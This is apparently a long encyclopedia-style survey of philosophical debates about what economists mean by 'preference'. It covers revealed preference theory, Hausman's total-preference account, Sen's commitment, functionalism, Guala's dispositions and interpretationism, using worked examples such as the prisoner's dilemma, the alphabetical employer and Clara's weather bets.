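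Sen follows everyday speech. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, explain that his argument in *Rational Fools* depends on distinguishing narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Marta would act from self-interest if her brother were paying her well. She would act from sympathy if the thought of him carrying the sofa alone would spoil her day at the sea, because his welfare would then be part of her own. She acts from commitment if she would have enjoyed the sea anyway and helps because she promised. Sen holds that in this last case she chooses against her preference.

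Sen concluded that one ranking per person is not enough and proposed adding metarankings, which are rankings of rankings. For example, Marta could rank Saturday's options by what she would enjoy and also by what she owes other people, and then rank the second ordering above the first as a guide to action.

Lehtinen discusses Sen's example of a plane passenger who lowers his window shade so that his neighbour can play a silly computer game. Sen thinks the passenger acts against his own preference. Hausman replies that an outsider who agrees with Sen has misidentified the alternatives. If the passenger accepts a rule of courtesy that excludes leaving the shade up, then he most prefers to lower it. Lehtinen finds it implausible that the passenger preferred the shade down, and writes that even if an outsider is mistaken about the passenger's options, the passenger is not. Hausman also refuses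 to count the rule as a constraint, because constraints are facts about what a person can choose, and the passenger could have left the shade up.

Lehtinen's objection seems right about how people use the word. Hausman can still describe Marta's conflict, though, by saying that she ranked the sea higher for enjoyment and helping higher in total. The two readings differ only in which ranking counts as her preference, so the choice between them depends on what each allows a theorist to do.

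### What total preferences do for game theory

Lehtinen finds four arguments for total preferences in Hausman's book and gives most weight to the one from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In a prisoner's dilemma played for money, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. They each get 3 euros if both cooperate and 1 euro if both defect. If only one defects, he gets 5 euros and the other gets nothing. A player who cares only about money should defect, because that earns him more whatever the other player does (5 euros instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but many people cooperate.

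Suppose Marta has promised to cooperate, and breaking a promise is as bad for her as losing 3 euros. Defecting is then worth 2 to her if the other player cooperates and −2 if he defects. Cooperating is worth 3 and 0 in the same cases, so the theory predicts that she will cooperate. On this view she isn't in a prisoner's dilemma, because in a prisoner's dilemma both players rank defecting above cooperating.

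If Marta's payoffs left out the promise, nobody could predict from them what she would do. Hausman asks, "If preference and belief do not determine choice, what will?" Lehtinen answers that game theorists already need something besides beliefs and preferences, namely a solution concept, a rule that picks out the strategies they expect players to follow. Someone who agrees with Sen could put commitment in the solution concept and say that Marta cooperates against her preference. But Lehtinen doubts that anyone could write down such a rule for games in general, and he favours total payoffs.

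Total preferences make the prediction easy once the payoffs are known, but they make the payoffs harder to find. An economist cannot tell from the sums of money which game Marta is playing and first has to learn how she feels about promises. Hausman accepts that economists need to study how players form their preferences as well as what follows from them.

### Weakness of will

Paul has decided that, all things considered, he should go to bed at eleven. At eleven he starts another episode of a series while thinking that this is a mistake.

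If nothing competes with preferences in determining choices, Paul preferred to watch the episode. But he had judged, considering everything he thought relevant, that going to bed was better. Hausman could say that Paul's ranking changed at eleven, which fits the choice but leaves out that Paul still thought he was making a mistake. Or Hausman could say that choice determination is only an idealization and fails here. He would then keep the ordinary description of Paul but concede that something other than preferences, beliefs and constraints moved Paul.

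Hausman thinks economists can leave such cases to others, because they are mostly interested in what follows from many people's choices and need only a rough account of how each person chooses. Lehtinen accepts this but argues that nobody can tell in advance whether a given choice is close enough to a typical economic problem for the rough account to work. Weakness of will may well affect the demand for cigarettes and for savings accounts that lock money away, and both are economic matters.

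A theorist who gives each person several rankings can describe Paul's case better. He can say that Paul and Marta each had an inclination that conflicted with their judgement, and that Marta followed her judgement while Paul followed his inclination. With total preferences alone, he could say only that both did what they preferred. But the extra rankings do not show beforehand which ranking a person will follow, so he cannot use them alone to predict what the person will choose.

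### Ranking what nobody can choose

Voters, like people who hold lottery tickets, rank outcomes that they don't get to choose. A voter chooses how to mark her ballot, but the electorate as a whole decides who wins. Her ranking of the possible winners still explains how she votes. It also connects her votes in different elections, because her past vote for P over Q helps to predict whether she will now vote for R or S only if it shows which policies or personalities she favours.

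Game theorists depend on such rankings. Suppose that Ana can sell her bicycle or lend it to Ben, who will then either return it or keep it. Ana ranks lending it and getting it back first, selling it second, and losing it to Ben last. Ben controls whether she gets the first or the last, but she has to compare both with a sale to decide whether to lend the bicycle. She also has to consider how Ben ranks returning it and keeping it. His ranking may be the reason she sells, even though he then never makes that choice. Hausman argues that if preferences covered only what people get to choose, nobody could define this game, since its payoffs include Ana's ranking of Ben's moves.

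A behaviourist can appeal to what Ana would choose if the decision were hers, but she could not make Ben return the bicycle of his own accord by choosing that he do so. If she decided for him, the outcome would be different, and she might value it less. Similarly, a voter who wants her candidate to win may be appalled at the thought of appointing him herself.

The encyclopedia mentions another option for the behaviourist, which is to ask people what they prefer and count their answers as verbal behaviour. This provides some data on preferences about election results and other people's moves. However, Ana's answer helps predict whether she will lend the bicycle only if the ranking she reports also affects what she does, and a mentalist would call that ranking her preference.

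### Picking one of two identical tins

A person can also take one option without preferring it to the others. A shopper who wants tomato soup faces a row of identical tins and takes one. In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this picking. Cass Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, quotes their definition of choosing, which is that a person chooses when differences in her preferences determine which thing she takes. By this definition, the shopper chooses to have soup rather than go without, but only picks which tin to take.

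If a shopper buys one of two tins, her purchase supports only the conclusion that she did not rank the other tin higher, but a choice ordering based on it could easily rank the tin she took above the other. If she takes the left tin on Monday and the right one on Tuesday, she may be indifferent, her tastes may have changed, or she may be choosing inconsistently. An economist could test for indifference by taking a cent off the price of the right-hand tin. If she is indifferent, the discount should be enough to make her choose that tin. The test would also separate indifference from an inability to compare, since someone who can't decide between a career in law and one in music will not usually choose law because the firm adds a cent to its offer. But the test assumes that the shopper notices the discount and cares about a cent, so it relies on knowledge of her attitudes as well as her purchases.

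Hausman's account allows for picking, because choice determination requires only that a shopper not take an option when she prefers another available one. When two tins tie for first place, she may take either. Stone, in *The Concept of Picking*, distinguishes picking from acting on a hunch or a brute desire and from tossing a coin. A shopper who takes the left tin on a hunch that it is fresher is not picking, because she has a preference, however poor her grounds for it. Stone also argues that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. A shopper who picks can justify taking a tin, but she neither has nor needs a reason to take that tin rather than the other.

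### Preferences as judgements of desirability

Richard Bradley, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, holds a related view, but his purpose in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017) is to set out how agents with limited time and knowledge ought to decide. *Judgementalism about normative decision theory* describes his position as the claim that preferences are all-things-considered judgements of relative desirability, and that no other attitudes rationally constrain choice.

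Hausman and Bradley both take preferences to be total comparisons made from the agent's point of view. But Hausman describes the concept economists use to explain what people do, so he needs preferences to determine choices. Bradley is concerned with what it is rational to do, so he only needs preferences to determine what an agent should choose. Bradley's view makes Paul easier to describe. Paul judged bed more desirable, so he preferred it, and he was irrational to start another episode. But an economist who knows Paul's preferences in this sense can't be sure what he will do. In *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, Bradley (2022) answers critics of his claims about how preference and choice are related.

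If preferences are judgements, an agent has no preference between two alternatives until she has compared them. Suppose Lena cares most about quiet and knows that flat D is quieter than flat E, but has never compared the two flats. She doesn't yet prefer D. *Judgementalism about normative decision theory* argues that her other attitudes can still constrain what she can rationally choose, and it would be odd if Lena were free to take E just because she hadn't made the comparison. The paper therefore proposes that a preference reflects how desirable the alternatives are in light of all her relevant attitudes, whether or not she has made the judgement. She needs to do less thinking on this view, since she already prefers D, but her preference is no longer a distinct state of mind that she could notice in herself.

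### Whether economists need a definition

Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, rejects both Hausman's account of preference and the search for one. He argues that economics doesn't need an explicit definition of preference. A geometer can prove theorems about points and lines without defining "point" beyond the axioms, and perhaps an economist can treat "preference" the same way. Angner still credits Hausman with a useful model of the theory, meaning one interpretation of it among others.

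Angner adds that the leading economists of the post-war decades treated preferences as a starting point and refused to connect them with anything subjective. Hausman grants that this is true of important figures such as Samuelson, but thinks that they misdescribed their own practice. He also thinks that economists who leave the term undefined and never ask what preferences are can easily overlook that preferences among actions depend on beliefs about their consequences and on preferences among those consequences. The voter's ballot depends on who she thinks can win and whom she wants to win. Without this structure, an economist could say only that she cast the vote she preferred.

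Angner's other main objection is that the account demands too much thinking. He reads Hausman as committing economists to a theory in which people weigh many partial evaluations to reach a total one, and he argues that cognitive science has refuted such theories. The encyclopedia cites work that lends support to this objection. Feelings that do not depend on thinking seem to influence total preferences directly, and people come to like many foods through habit. Some psychologists hold that people construct a preference only when asked for it, so the question's wording affects the result. The partial evaluations people give as their reasons may often be after-the-fact rationalizations.

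Hausman replies that he never meant economists to adopt a theory of how people do this weighing, though he admits that some of his wording suggested it. He now explains that calling preferences evaluations means only that they are rankings that influence choices, wherever the rankings come from, however complex they are, and whether or not they are rational. A liking for salty food acquired in childhood can therefore be part of a total evaluation.

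This answers the objection, but it leaves much less of an evaluation than the word suggests. Suppose the shopper always reaches for the tin on the left, out of a habit she is unaware of. Hausman says that everything that influences a choice, apart from beliefs and constraints, does so through preferences. If so, the habit is part of her preferences, and she prefers tins on the left. Any apparent case of picking would then turn out to be choosing once a psychologist found its cause. But Hausman also says that a total evaluation depends on the considerations the agent finds relevant. The shopper does not regard the tins' position as relevant, so by that standard she is indifferent between them, and the habit only breaks the tie.

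The difference hardly matters for the shopper, since Hausman's theory allows her to take either tin, but it matters for Paul. Although his urge to watch another episode influenced what he did, he did not consider it a good enough reason to stay up. If his preference includes every influence on him, the description leaves out his weakness of will. If it includes only what he regards as relevant, weighted as he thinks it deserves, his preference did not determine his choice. The broad version suits economists who want to predict what people do. The narrower version keeps more of the ordinary meaning of "evaluation", but it applies only to agents who can regard things as relevant.

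Even the broad version is more than a choice ordering. The alphabetical employer's scores influenced whom she hired, whereas the ranking that fits her hires influenced none of them, so her scores are better candidates for an evaluation. But if an evaluation is only a ranking that influences choice, it is unclear why it has to be in a mind. Hausman accepts that committees and robots can have preferences of a kind, and he now limits his mentalist account to people.

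## Preference as a state that plays a causal role

Suppose someone asks why Ruth bought 2 apples and 2 pears in week 1, and an economist answers that she preferred them to the other fruit she could afford. If preferring a bundle only means choosing it over others within her budget, this means she chose the fruit because she chose it. This is the self-explanation objection to the strong form of revealed preference theory. Beck points out that economists often cite preferences as causes of choices, but no event can cause itself.

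A behaviourist can reply that a preference is a pattern across many choices rather than any single choice. This removes the circularity, but it does not make the preference a cause of Ruth's purchase. A pattern that includes the purchase cannot have produced it, just as a run of wet Mondays does not produce the rain on any one of them.

### Explaining by unifying

Kate Vredenburgh (2019) replies in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* that the objection assumes a view of explanation that behaviourists should reject. She recommends a unificationist view, on which people explain a fact by showing that it fits a pattern that covers many other facts. Newton's law of gravitation covers falling apples, the tides and the moon's orbit, and people found it illuminating even though Newton declined to say what caused gravity. Ruth's utility function might explain her purchases in the same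 way, since one short formula covers what she buys at many prices.

The employer who interviews in alphabetical order is a test case for this reply. The ranking c, d, b, a covers her hires from all fifteen possible sets of applicants, so it unifies them fully. Yet someone who wants to know why she took c when d had also applied learns nothing from it about the order of the interviews. A unificationist can answer that her scores and her stopping rule unify more, because they also cover the hires she makes after reversing the order and what she says about the candidates. That seems right, but it is awkward for a behaviourist, because her scores are not a pattern in her hires. The reply shows that a pattern of choice can explain something, but it gives no reason to consider only choices when a wider set of facts would explain more.

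In a later paper, *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, Vredenburgh (2023) argues that behavioural preferences can also explain causally. Such explanations work well when many different mechanisms could produce the same behaviour, when nobody can separate the agent's own preferences from the environment, and when the environment is an important cause. Gary Becker gave an example of the last condition in 1962. If apples become more expensive, households on average buy fewer of them even if each household picks at random from what it can afford, because the price rise removes many of the apple-heavy bundles. Vredenburgh concludes only that social scientists have no causal grounds for banning such explanations altogether. Becker's example supports that conclusion, though in it the budget, rather than preference, explains the fall in purchases.

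### Whether one choice can cause another

Some defenders of behaviourism appeal to a popular account of causation, on which X causes Y if an intervention that changed X and nothing else would change Y. Choices can cause other choices in this sense. For example, a cook who had not chosen to turn on the gas would not have chosen to light a match.

Beck argues that this does not help with the cases economists care about. According to a standard axiom of expected utility theory, if Nora prefers coffee to tea, she also prefers a coin toss that might win her coffee to one that might win her tea. If her preferences are nothing but choices, her taking coffee must cause her to pick the coffee toss. Suppose someone jogs her elbow so that her hand closes on the tea. Nothing else about her has changed, so she will still pick the coffee toss. Changing both choices would require changing whatever in Nora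 produces them, and Beck thinks that economists who talk of preferences as causes mean something of that kind.

The behaviourist can also say that contexts cause choices, and that a preference only summarizes which context leads to which choice. Beck tests this view with the example of two neighbours who give nothing to the local Christmas fair. One is sorry that the fair won't take place, but doesn't give because he thinks nobody else will. The other hates Christmas fairs. The first man's regret is good evidence that he would contribute if the others did. This is easy to explain if a preference is a state that helps cause both his feelings and his choices. A behaviourist can record afterwards that he gave once his neighbours did, but has no simple explanation of why his regret was evidence beforehand that he would.

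### Functionalism and the comparison with physics

Dietrich and List take preferences to be states of this kind, and they argue from three premises. First, the best theories of economic choice contain rankings and functions that play the role of preferences and beliefs. Second, people in any normal science provisionally accept as real whatever their best theory requires, unless they have separate reasons to doubt the theory. Third, economics is a normal science. They conclude that economists should provisionally accept preferences and beliefs as real.

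Physicists reason this way about things they cannot see. An electron leaves a trail of droplets in a cloud chamber, and few people conclude that only the trail exists. The Standard Model of particle physics required the Higgs boson for decades before anyone detected it. Dietrich and List add that the evidence for a theory often differs from its subject. Archaeologists dig up pots to learn how people lived, and economists can likewise study purchases to learn what buyers want.

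A behaviourist will probably object to the first premise. A demographer's theory may require the average family, with its 1.7 children, but nobody thinks such a family exists. Perhaps a utility function is the same kind of summary. Dietrich and List accept that parts of the function, such as its zero point and unit, are arbitrary, but they hold that the rest corresponds to something in the agent.

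Their best evidence is a case of Sen's in which a guest's choices don't settle why he made them, though that question seems to have an answer. At dinner, the host offers a large, a medium and a small apple, and the guest takes the medium one. When the large apple has gone, he takes the small one. No ranking of apples fits both choices. He may be following a rule against taking the biggest, he may want the host's approval, or he may have a complicated ranking of apples on particular occasions. His choices fit all three explanations, but the explanations differ in what he would say if asked and what he would do elsewhere. If the host could never find out who took which apple, a guest who only wanted approval would take the large one. The behaviourist can add this choice to the pattern, but to guess what the guest would choose, she has to ask what moved him.

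On a functionalist view, a state is a preference because of the part it plays in producing behaviour. Clarke (2020), in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, illustrates what this role might be with a listener called Eve. She has a utility of 100 for hearing Aerosmith and 80 for hearing Beyoncé, and she thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the top card of a deck is a diamond. One bet gets her Beyoncé if the card is a diamond and Aerosmith otherwise, so its expected utility is 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 100 = 95. The opposite bet gets her Aerosmith if the card is a diamond and Beyoncé otherwise, so its expected utility is 85. She therefore ranks Aerosmith for certain first, then the first bet, then the second, then Beyoncé for certain.

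For Eve to have these utilities, she must have internal states that, if changed, would change her choices in line with the formula. A fuller account would add other connections. Her utility for Aerosmith might rise if she spent time with their fans, and might make her smile when one of their songs came on. Her probability of drawing a diamond might change if she saw how often diamonds were drawn. Economists may need only the connection with choice, but the everyday idea of wanting something involves many of the others. In a cautious version of the claim, Dietrich and List treat playing this causal role as a sign of a mental state, and allow that such a state may also involve feeling.

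### Narrowing down the mechanisms

Thoma objects that economists' preferences do not play the role of any everyday desire. In her example, a woman drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and thinks coffee would make her nervous. To fit both choices into one ranking, an economist has to rank options like "tea before an important meeting" and "coffee on a quiet day", which are much more specific than the objects of everyday desires.

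Beck replies that a preference can be the whole mechanism that leads the woman to choose coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings. She need not be aware of all of it, and parts can be inactive on a quiet day. Hausman adds that recorded choices are no more detailed than desires, since all she does is drink coffee on one day and tea on another.

Thoma anticipated Beck's argument. If the preference is whatever process leads the woman to choose coffee, then "she chose coffee because she preferred it" means only that whatever made her choose coffee made her choose it. The mentalist adds a hidden state without explaining anything more, so parsimony favours a behavioural reading of preference.

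Beck argues that the objection proves too much, because it would also apply to a woman who compared the drinks with everything in mind and decided that coffee was better. Saying that she then chose according to her ranking would still explain little about that one choice. Beck also argues that economists rarely try to explain a single choice. They want to explain large sets of choices, and there a preference does give information about causes.

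He borrows the idea of a program explanation from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit. When boiling water cracks a sealed flask, the impact of certain molecules breaks the glass. But the heat also explains the crack, because at that temperature some molecules were almost certain to hit the glass hard enough. Similarly, a preference explains a person's choices by excluding every mechanism that could not have produced the whole set of choices, without identifying the one that did.

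Suppose an economist sees the coffee drinker only on days without meetings. She takes coffee every time, so he gives coffee a higher utility than tea in all circumstances. This summarizes his records correctly, but it is false as a claim about what produces her choices, because it excludes any mechanism that responds to meetings, and she has such a mechanism. The causal reading therefore adds a claim that can be false even when the summary is correct.

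The example works against a behaviourist who considers only actual choices. One who includes hypothetical choices can also call the economist's ranking false, since the woman would take tea before a meeting. But Hausman points out that a hypothetical choice is a prediction, not a choice. Anyone who makes this prediction attributes to her a present disposition to take tea if she believed that she had a meeting. The behaviourist is then also talking about a present state of the agent, and the remaining dispute is about what sort of state it is.

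### Dispositions with many possible causes

Francesco Guala (2019) argues in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* that a preference is a disposition that need not belong to a mind. A thing has a disposition when something about it makes it behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. For example, salt is soluble because something about it makes it dissolve in water, and people could rely on this long before they knew about ions. Preferences are belief-dependent dispositions because the circumstances that lead to a choice include the agent's beliefs.

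Many different mechanisms can underlie the same disposition. In Guala's example, Tony once fell ill after eating pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since. The first time, he felt nauseous. The second time, he felt fine but remembered the illness and decided against it. The third time, he refused out of habit. The statement that Tony prefers not to eat pepperoni pizza is still true and useful.

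The drawback is that dispositions do not explain how anything works. Molière made fun of doctors who said that opium puts people to sleep because of its sleep-inducing power. Guala responds by dividing the labour between economists, who use preferences to explain behaviour, and others, who explain why the preferences are as they are. For example, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory includes a value function that falls more steeply for losses than it rises for gains. An economist can use this shape to predict choices and leave psychologists to explain it.

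Guala doubts that this second kind of explanation always belongs to psychology, and he shows why by comparing a person with a committee. A buyer compares three cars, X, Y and Z, and a three-member university committee compares three candidates, Smith, Jones and Brown.

| Buyer's criterion | Committee member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | Member 1 | X / Smith | Y / Jones | Z / Brown |
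| Speed | Member 2 | Z / Brown | X / Smith | Y / Jones |
| Price | Member 3 | Y / Jones | Z / Brown | X / Smith |

The buyer takes whichever car of a pair is better in more respects, as Lena did with her flats, and so he prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The committee has to compare candidates in pairs and decide by majority vote. Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown, and Brown beats Smith, each time by two votes to one. The two patterns are identical, but their causes and remedies differ. The buyer uses a shortcut because weighing comfort against price is hard, and he might escape the cycle if he took more trouble or saw the cars described differently. Neither change would help the committee, because each member already has a transitive ranking and the cycle comes from combining the rankings by majority vote. The university would have to change its rules to remove the cycle.

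Economists and biologists regularly apply the theory of choice to agents other than individual people. Mice that must work for different kinds of water respond to the amount of work much as shoppers respond to prices. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are slower to leave a good shell than a poor one. A family in which one parent prefers the mountains and the other the sea may spend half of every holiday in the mountains and half by the sea, a pattern that doesn't reflect any one member's ranking.

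A functionalist could accept these cases as different things playing the same role, and conclude that crabs and committees have mental states too. Guala replies that this conclusion would be worth drawing only if one science of the mind explained the preferences of people, crabs, committees and robots, and he thinks such a science unlikely. His slogan is "Sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans". He and the functionalists agree that something in the agent produces its choices, so much of their disagreement is about how broadly to apply the word "mental".

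Guala persuaded Hausman to limit his mentalist account to people, and to allow that animals, committees and robots have preferences in Guala's sense. Hausman admits that this makes his account less general than a theory that identifies preferences with choices. The restriction suits a theory about what an agent finds relevant. The car buyer found comfort, speed and price relevant, but it is hard to name anything the committee found relevant beyond what its members found relevant.

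### Whether functional roles collapse into patterns of choice

Clarke argues that functionalism may require much less of an agent than it appears to. Suppose Eve grew up among Aerosmith fans and picks Aerosmith, but would have picked Beyoncé if she had grown up among Beyoncé fans. The functionalist adds a middle step, in which her upbringing sets her utilities and her utilities determine her choice.

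Clarke shows that we can supply this middle step by definition alone. Upbringing can affect Eve's choice only through some physical state of hers. We can call that state H₁ if she grew up among Aerosmith fans and H₂ if she grew up among Beyoncé fans. Then we can define "Eve has a higher utility for Aerosmith" as "Eve is in H₁", and "Eve has a higher utility for Beyoncé" as "Eve is in H₂". The functionalist's hypothesis is then true, though we have learned nothing about Eve except which upbringing leads to which choice. With more circumstances the definitions become longer ("H₁ or H₇ or H₃₀"), but the method is the same.

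An obvious objection is that such a list of states is not a real feature of Eve. Whether something is solid, liquid or gas is a genuine variable, but whether it is "a red solid or a blue liquid" rather than "a blue solid or a red liquid" doesn't seem to be. The functionalist then has to say which inner variables are genuine, and Clarke thinks that both a permissive answer and a strict one have problems. If any variable is allowed, functionalism becomes a claim about which inputs lead to which choices, which a behaviourist could accept. A strict rule, for instance that each utility must have its own place in the brain, commits economists to the kind of risky claims about anatomy that functionalists had hoped to avoid.

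The collapse would also weaken Beck's program explanations. If any collection of states can count as a preference, then attributing a preference to an agent rules out only the mechanisms that would fail to produce her choices. A complete list of her hypothetical choices rules out those mechanisms too.

Clarke favors a milder restriction, on which a variable is genuine only if some intervention could in principle change its value. But he thinks that even on this restriction, a voter's utilities are genuine variables only if some change to her brain would make her rank a centrist first, a neo-Nazi second, a free-market liberal third and a Stalinist fourth. He finds it hard to believe that any voter is so malleable.

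This drawback may be minor, since "in principle" includes changes that no surgeon could make. And a restriction like this gives sensible results for the alphabetical employer. Suppose a functionalist claims that the ranking c, d, b, a reflects utilities inside her. Then some change in her utility for a should move a up to second place and leave the other three in order. While she interviews alphabetically, no change to her scores or her standard can do this. She always interviews a first, so she hires a every time if a is good enough, and otherwise only when nobody else applies. Her own scores pass the test. If she changed her score for a to 2, a would be second in her own ranking, between d and c. So a functionalist can distinguish her evaluation from the ranking that merely fits her hires without saying where in her brain either would be.

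### Preferences as the best interpretation

Interpretationists avoid Clarke's dilemma because they do not identify a preference with an inner state. They hold that an agent has a preference if the best overall explanation of its behaviour attributes that preference to it, together with suitable beliefs. Unlike behaviourists, they assign beliefs and preferences together and do not define any single preference in terms of choices.

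Donald Davidson developed the idea by asking how someone could understand a stranger. The interpreter has to work out the stranger's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words all at once, and can do so only by assuming that he is mostly reasonable. Davidson called this the principle of charity. Dietrich and List apply it to the dinner guest when they say that calling him irrational would be a bad explanation of how he picks apples. The principle also helps to explain why Davidson thought preferences have to be transitive. If attributing preferences is a way of making sense of an agent, then an interpreter can attribute few preferences to someone who chooses A over B, B over C and C over A.

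David Lewis described decision theory as a systematic account of "well-chosen platitudes about belief, desire, preference, and choice". On this view, an agent's preferences are those that, together with his beliefs, come closest to making these platitudes true of him. Lewis also thought that brain states play the roles the platitudes describe, so he was a functionalist as well.

Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dietrich and List give the example of a cat that comes into the kitchen while its owner is preparing food. Nobody could predict this from the cat's nerve cells, but someone who supposes that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen can predict it easily. If the smell of food then comes from the living room, they can change the prediction just as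 easily. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour people can reliably predict in this way really has beliefs and desires.

Dietrich and List use the cat to argue that preferences are real states at a higher level than nerve cells. They and the interpretationists disagree most clearly when two interpretations are equally good. Dietrich and List would look for new evidence, because they assume there may well be a fact to find. An interpretationist can say that if the two are still equally good given all possible evidence, nothing further makes one of them correct. Interpretationism also leaves open why the intentional stance works so well on cats. A functionalist can answer that something in the cat keeps track of food and something else drives the cat towards it. An interpretationist can accept this as biology, but doesn't make it part of what having a preference is.

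### What each view requires inside the agent

The alphabetical employer separates most of these views, because the ranking that fits her hires differs from her own.

| View | What must be inside the agent | Is c, d, b, a the employer's preference ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed preference theory (strong form) | Nothing in particular | Yes |
| Interpretationism | Nothing in particular, if beliefs and preferences together make the best sense of the agent | No, once her remarks and later hires count as evidence |
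| Preferences as dispositions | Some mechanism, of any kind, that produces the choices | Yes, while she interviews alphabetically |
| Functionalism, any inner variable | Any collection of states that links circumstances to choices | Yes |
| Functionalism, adjustable variables only | States that could change separately and would alter her choices if they did | No |
| Hausman's account of people | A ranking that takes in everything she finds relevant | No |

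The views also differ on what someone could learn by looking inside the brain. Suppose a neuroscientist found that Eve's brain stores a separate answer for every menu and contains nothing that rises or falls with how much she likes Aerosmith. A strong revealed preference theorist would still say that she prefers Aerosmith to Beyoncé, and so would Guala. An interpretationist could agree, unless a better explanation of her behaviour turned up. A functionalist who accepts only adjustable variables would have to withdraw the claim that she has a utility for Aerosmith. Raising such a utility would change her choices from many menus, whereas changing one stored answer would change her choice from only one.

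## Whether choices can fix preferences without beliefs

Guala uses an example of two diners to show that people with opposite preferences can make the same choice when their beliefs differ. Tony and Vincent both have dinner at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to its rival, Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly believes that it is closed tonight. An observer who recorded only where they ate would rank Bella Napoli first for both men, and would not expect Tony to switch to Vesuvio once he learned that it was open.

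Philosophers of economics call this the argument from belief. If a preference were nothing but a pattern of choice, an economist could infer it from the choices without asking what the agent believed. But what Tony's dinner reveals about his preferences depends on what he believed about Vesuvio. The theorems of Samuelson, Houthakker and Afriat avoid the problem because they concern buyers who know what is on sale. Beck notes that models of consumer choice usually leave beliefs out because they assume that all the relevant beliefs are correct. That assumption is reasonable for apples and pears on a market stall, but less so for shares, insurance or restaurants that may be shut.

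An economist might try to work out Tony's beliefs from his behaviour too. If Tony walks past Vesuvio without trying the door, the economist can infer that he thinks it is closed only by assuming that he would rather eat there, since someone who preferred Bella Napoli would walk past anyway. Guala describes this as a circle, because the economist needs beliefs to infer preferences from behaviour and preferences to infer beliefs.

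### Probability and value in a bet

Expected utility theory seems to offer a solution, since its theorems show how to derive probabilities and utilities together from choices among bets. Suppose Clara can bet on rain tomorrow or on dry weather, and the prize for either bet is a free taxi ride home that day. She bets on rain. She is also indifferent between the dry-weather bet and a coin toss that gives her the rain bet on heads and nothing on tails. So the rain bet is worth twice as much to her as the dry-weather bet.

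If a taxi ride is worth as much to her in dry weather as in rain, then her valuing the bets 2 to 1 shows that she thinks rain twice as likely as dry weather, which would make its probability 2/3. But if the ride is worth twice as much to her in the rain, she would value the bets 2 to 1 even if she thought rain and dry weather equally likely.

| Probability of rain | Value of a ride in rain | Value of a ride in dry weather | Bet on rain | Bet on dry weather |
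|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/10 | 18 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Each bet is worth the probability of winning multiplied by the value of the prize in the weather in which Clara wins it. If p is her probability for rain, and r and d are the values of a ride in rain and in dry weather, her choices show only that

p × r = 2 × (1 − p) × d

Any probability between 0 and 1 fits this equation, as long as r is 2(1 − p)/p times as large as d. More bets with other prizes would not narrow the range, because if the observer lowers his estimate of Clara's probability for rain, he can raise the value he assigns to every prize in the rain to match, and lower the value of every prize in dry weather. Each product of probability and value stays the same, so he still predicts the same choices.

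Leonard Savage, who in 1954 derived probabilities and utilities together from choices, avoided the problem by assuming that an outcome has the same value whatever the state of the world. With that assumption, 2/3 is the only answer. Clara's choices could show that she ranks the prizes in the same order in both kinds of weather, but not that each prize is worth as much in one as in the other. To test that directly, someone would have to let her choose between a ride in the rain and a ride in dry weather, which is impossible because nobody controls the weather. The assumption is more plausible if the outcomes are "getting home dry" and "getting home wet" instead of taxi rides, but an economist who describes them this way is already assuming something about what matters to her.

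All three rows of the table predict the same bets, so a behaviourist may reply that it makes no difference which is true. But their predictions differ once Clara's beliefs change. Suppose she hears and believes a forecast that gives rain a 50 per cent chance. If she already thought so, she will still value the bet on rain twice as highly as the other. If her probability was 2/3, she will now value the bets equally, and if it was 1/10, she will value the bet on rain 18 times as highly. An economist could tell these cases apart by watching her bet again, but only if he knew that she believed the forecast.

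### Thoma's limited mentalism

Some behaviourists answer the argument from belief by saying that economists use "preference" as a technical term. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Hausman considers this answer using the example of Romeo, who poisons himself because he thinks Juliet is dead when she has only taken a sleeping potion. Romeo could still have eloped with her, so an economist could say that he preferred* death to eloping with Juliet, where the asterisk marks a preference defined by choice. Hausman allows economists to define their terms as they like if they then use them as defined, but he thinks they do not. Shares in private prisons, which Hillary Clinton had proposed to shut down, rose sharply when Donald Trump was elected. To explain this, economists say investors want higher returns and had come to expect them from prisons. But investors cannot simply choose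 a higher return, so wanting one is not a preference*.

Thoma makes a larger concession. She agrees that economists cannot interpret Tony's choice without knowing what he believes, but argues that they need his beliefs only to say what he was choosing between. Beck quotes the two conditions she places on descriptions of an agent's options:

- The description must be consistent with what the agent believes about the nature and consequences of the available actions, provided those beliefs are consistent with each other.
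- It must include any feature of the situation that the agent perceives and that affects the choice, in the sense that she would sometimes choose differently if she believed the feature was absent.

Under the first condition, dinner at Vesuvio was not among Tony's options. He chose Bella Napoli over, say, staying at home, so his choice reveals nothing about how he ranks the two restaurants. Vincent believed that both were open, so his choice does reveal a preference for Bella Napoli. Under the second condition, if Tony avoids restaurants whenever he expects live music, the economist must include the music when describing his options. Once the options are described in this way, saying that Tony prefers one to another means only that he does or would choose it over the other. Thoma calls this view a limited mentalism because it attributes beliefs to the agent but no desires or other motives.

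The first condition needs some tightening. In *Objects of revealed preference*, Schwarz imagines someone who knows that one of two cups contains water and the other petrol, but mistakes the petrol for water and takes it. "Taking a cup of water" and "taking a cup of petrol" both seem consistent with his beliefs about what he can do, yet under these descriptions his choice would count as a preference for petrol. Thoma could require the economist to describe each cup as the agent believes it to be. His choice would then be described as taking the cup he believed held water.

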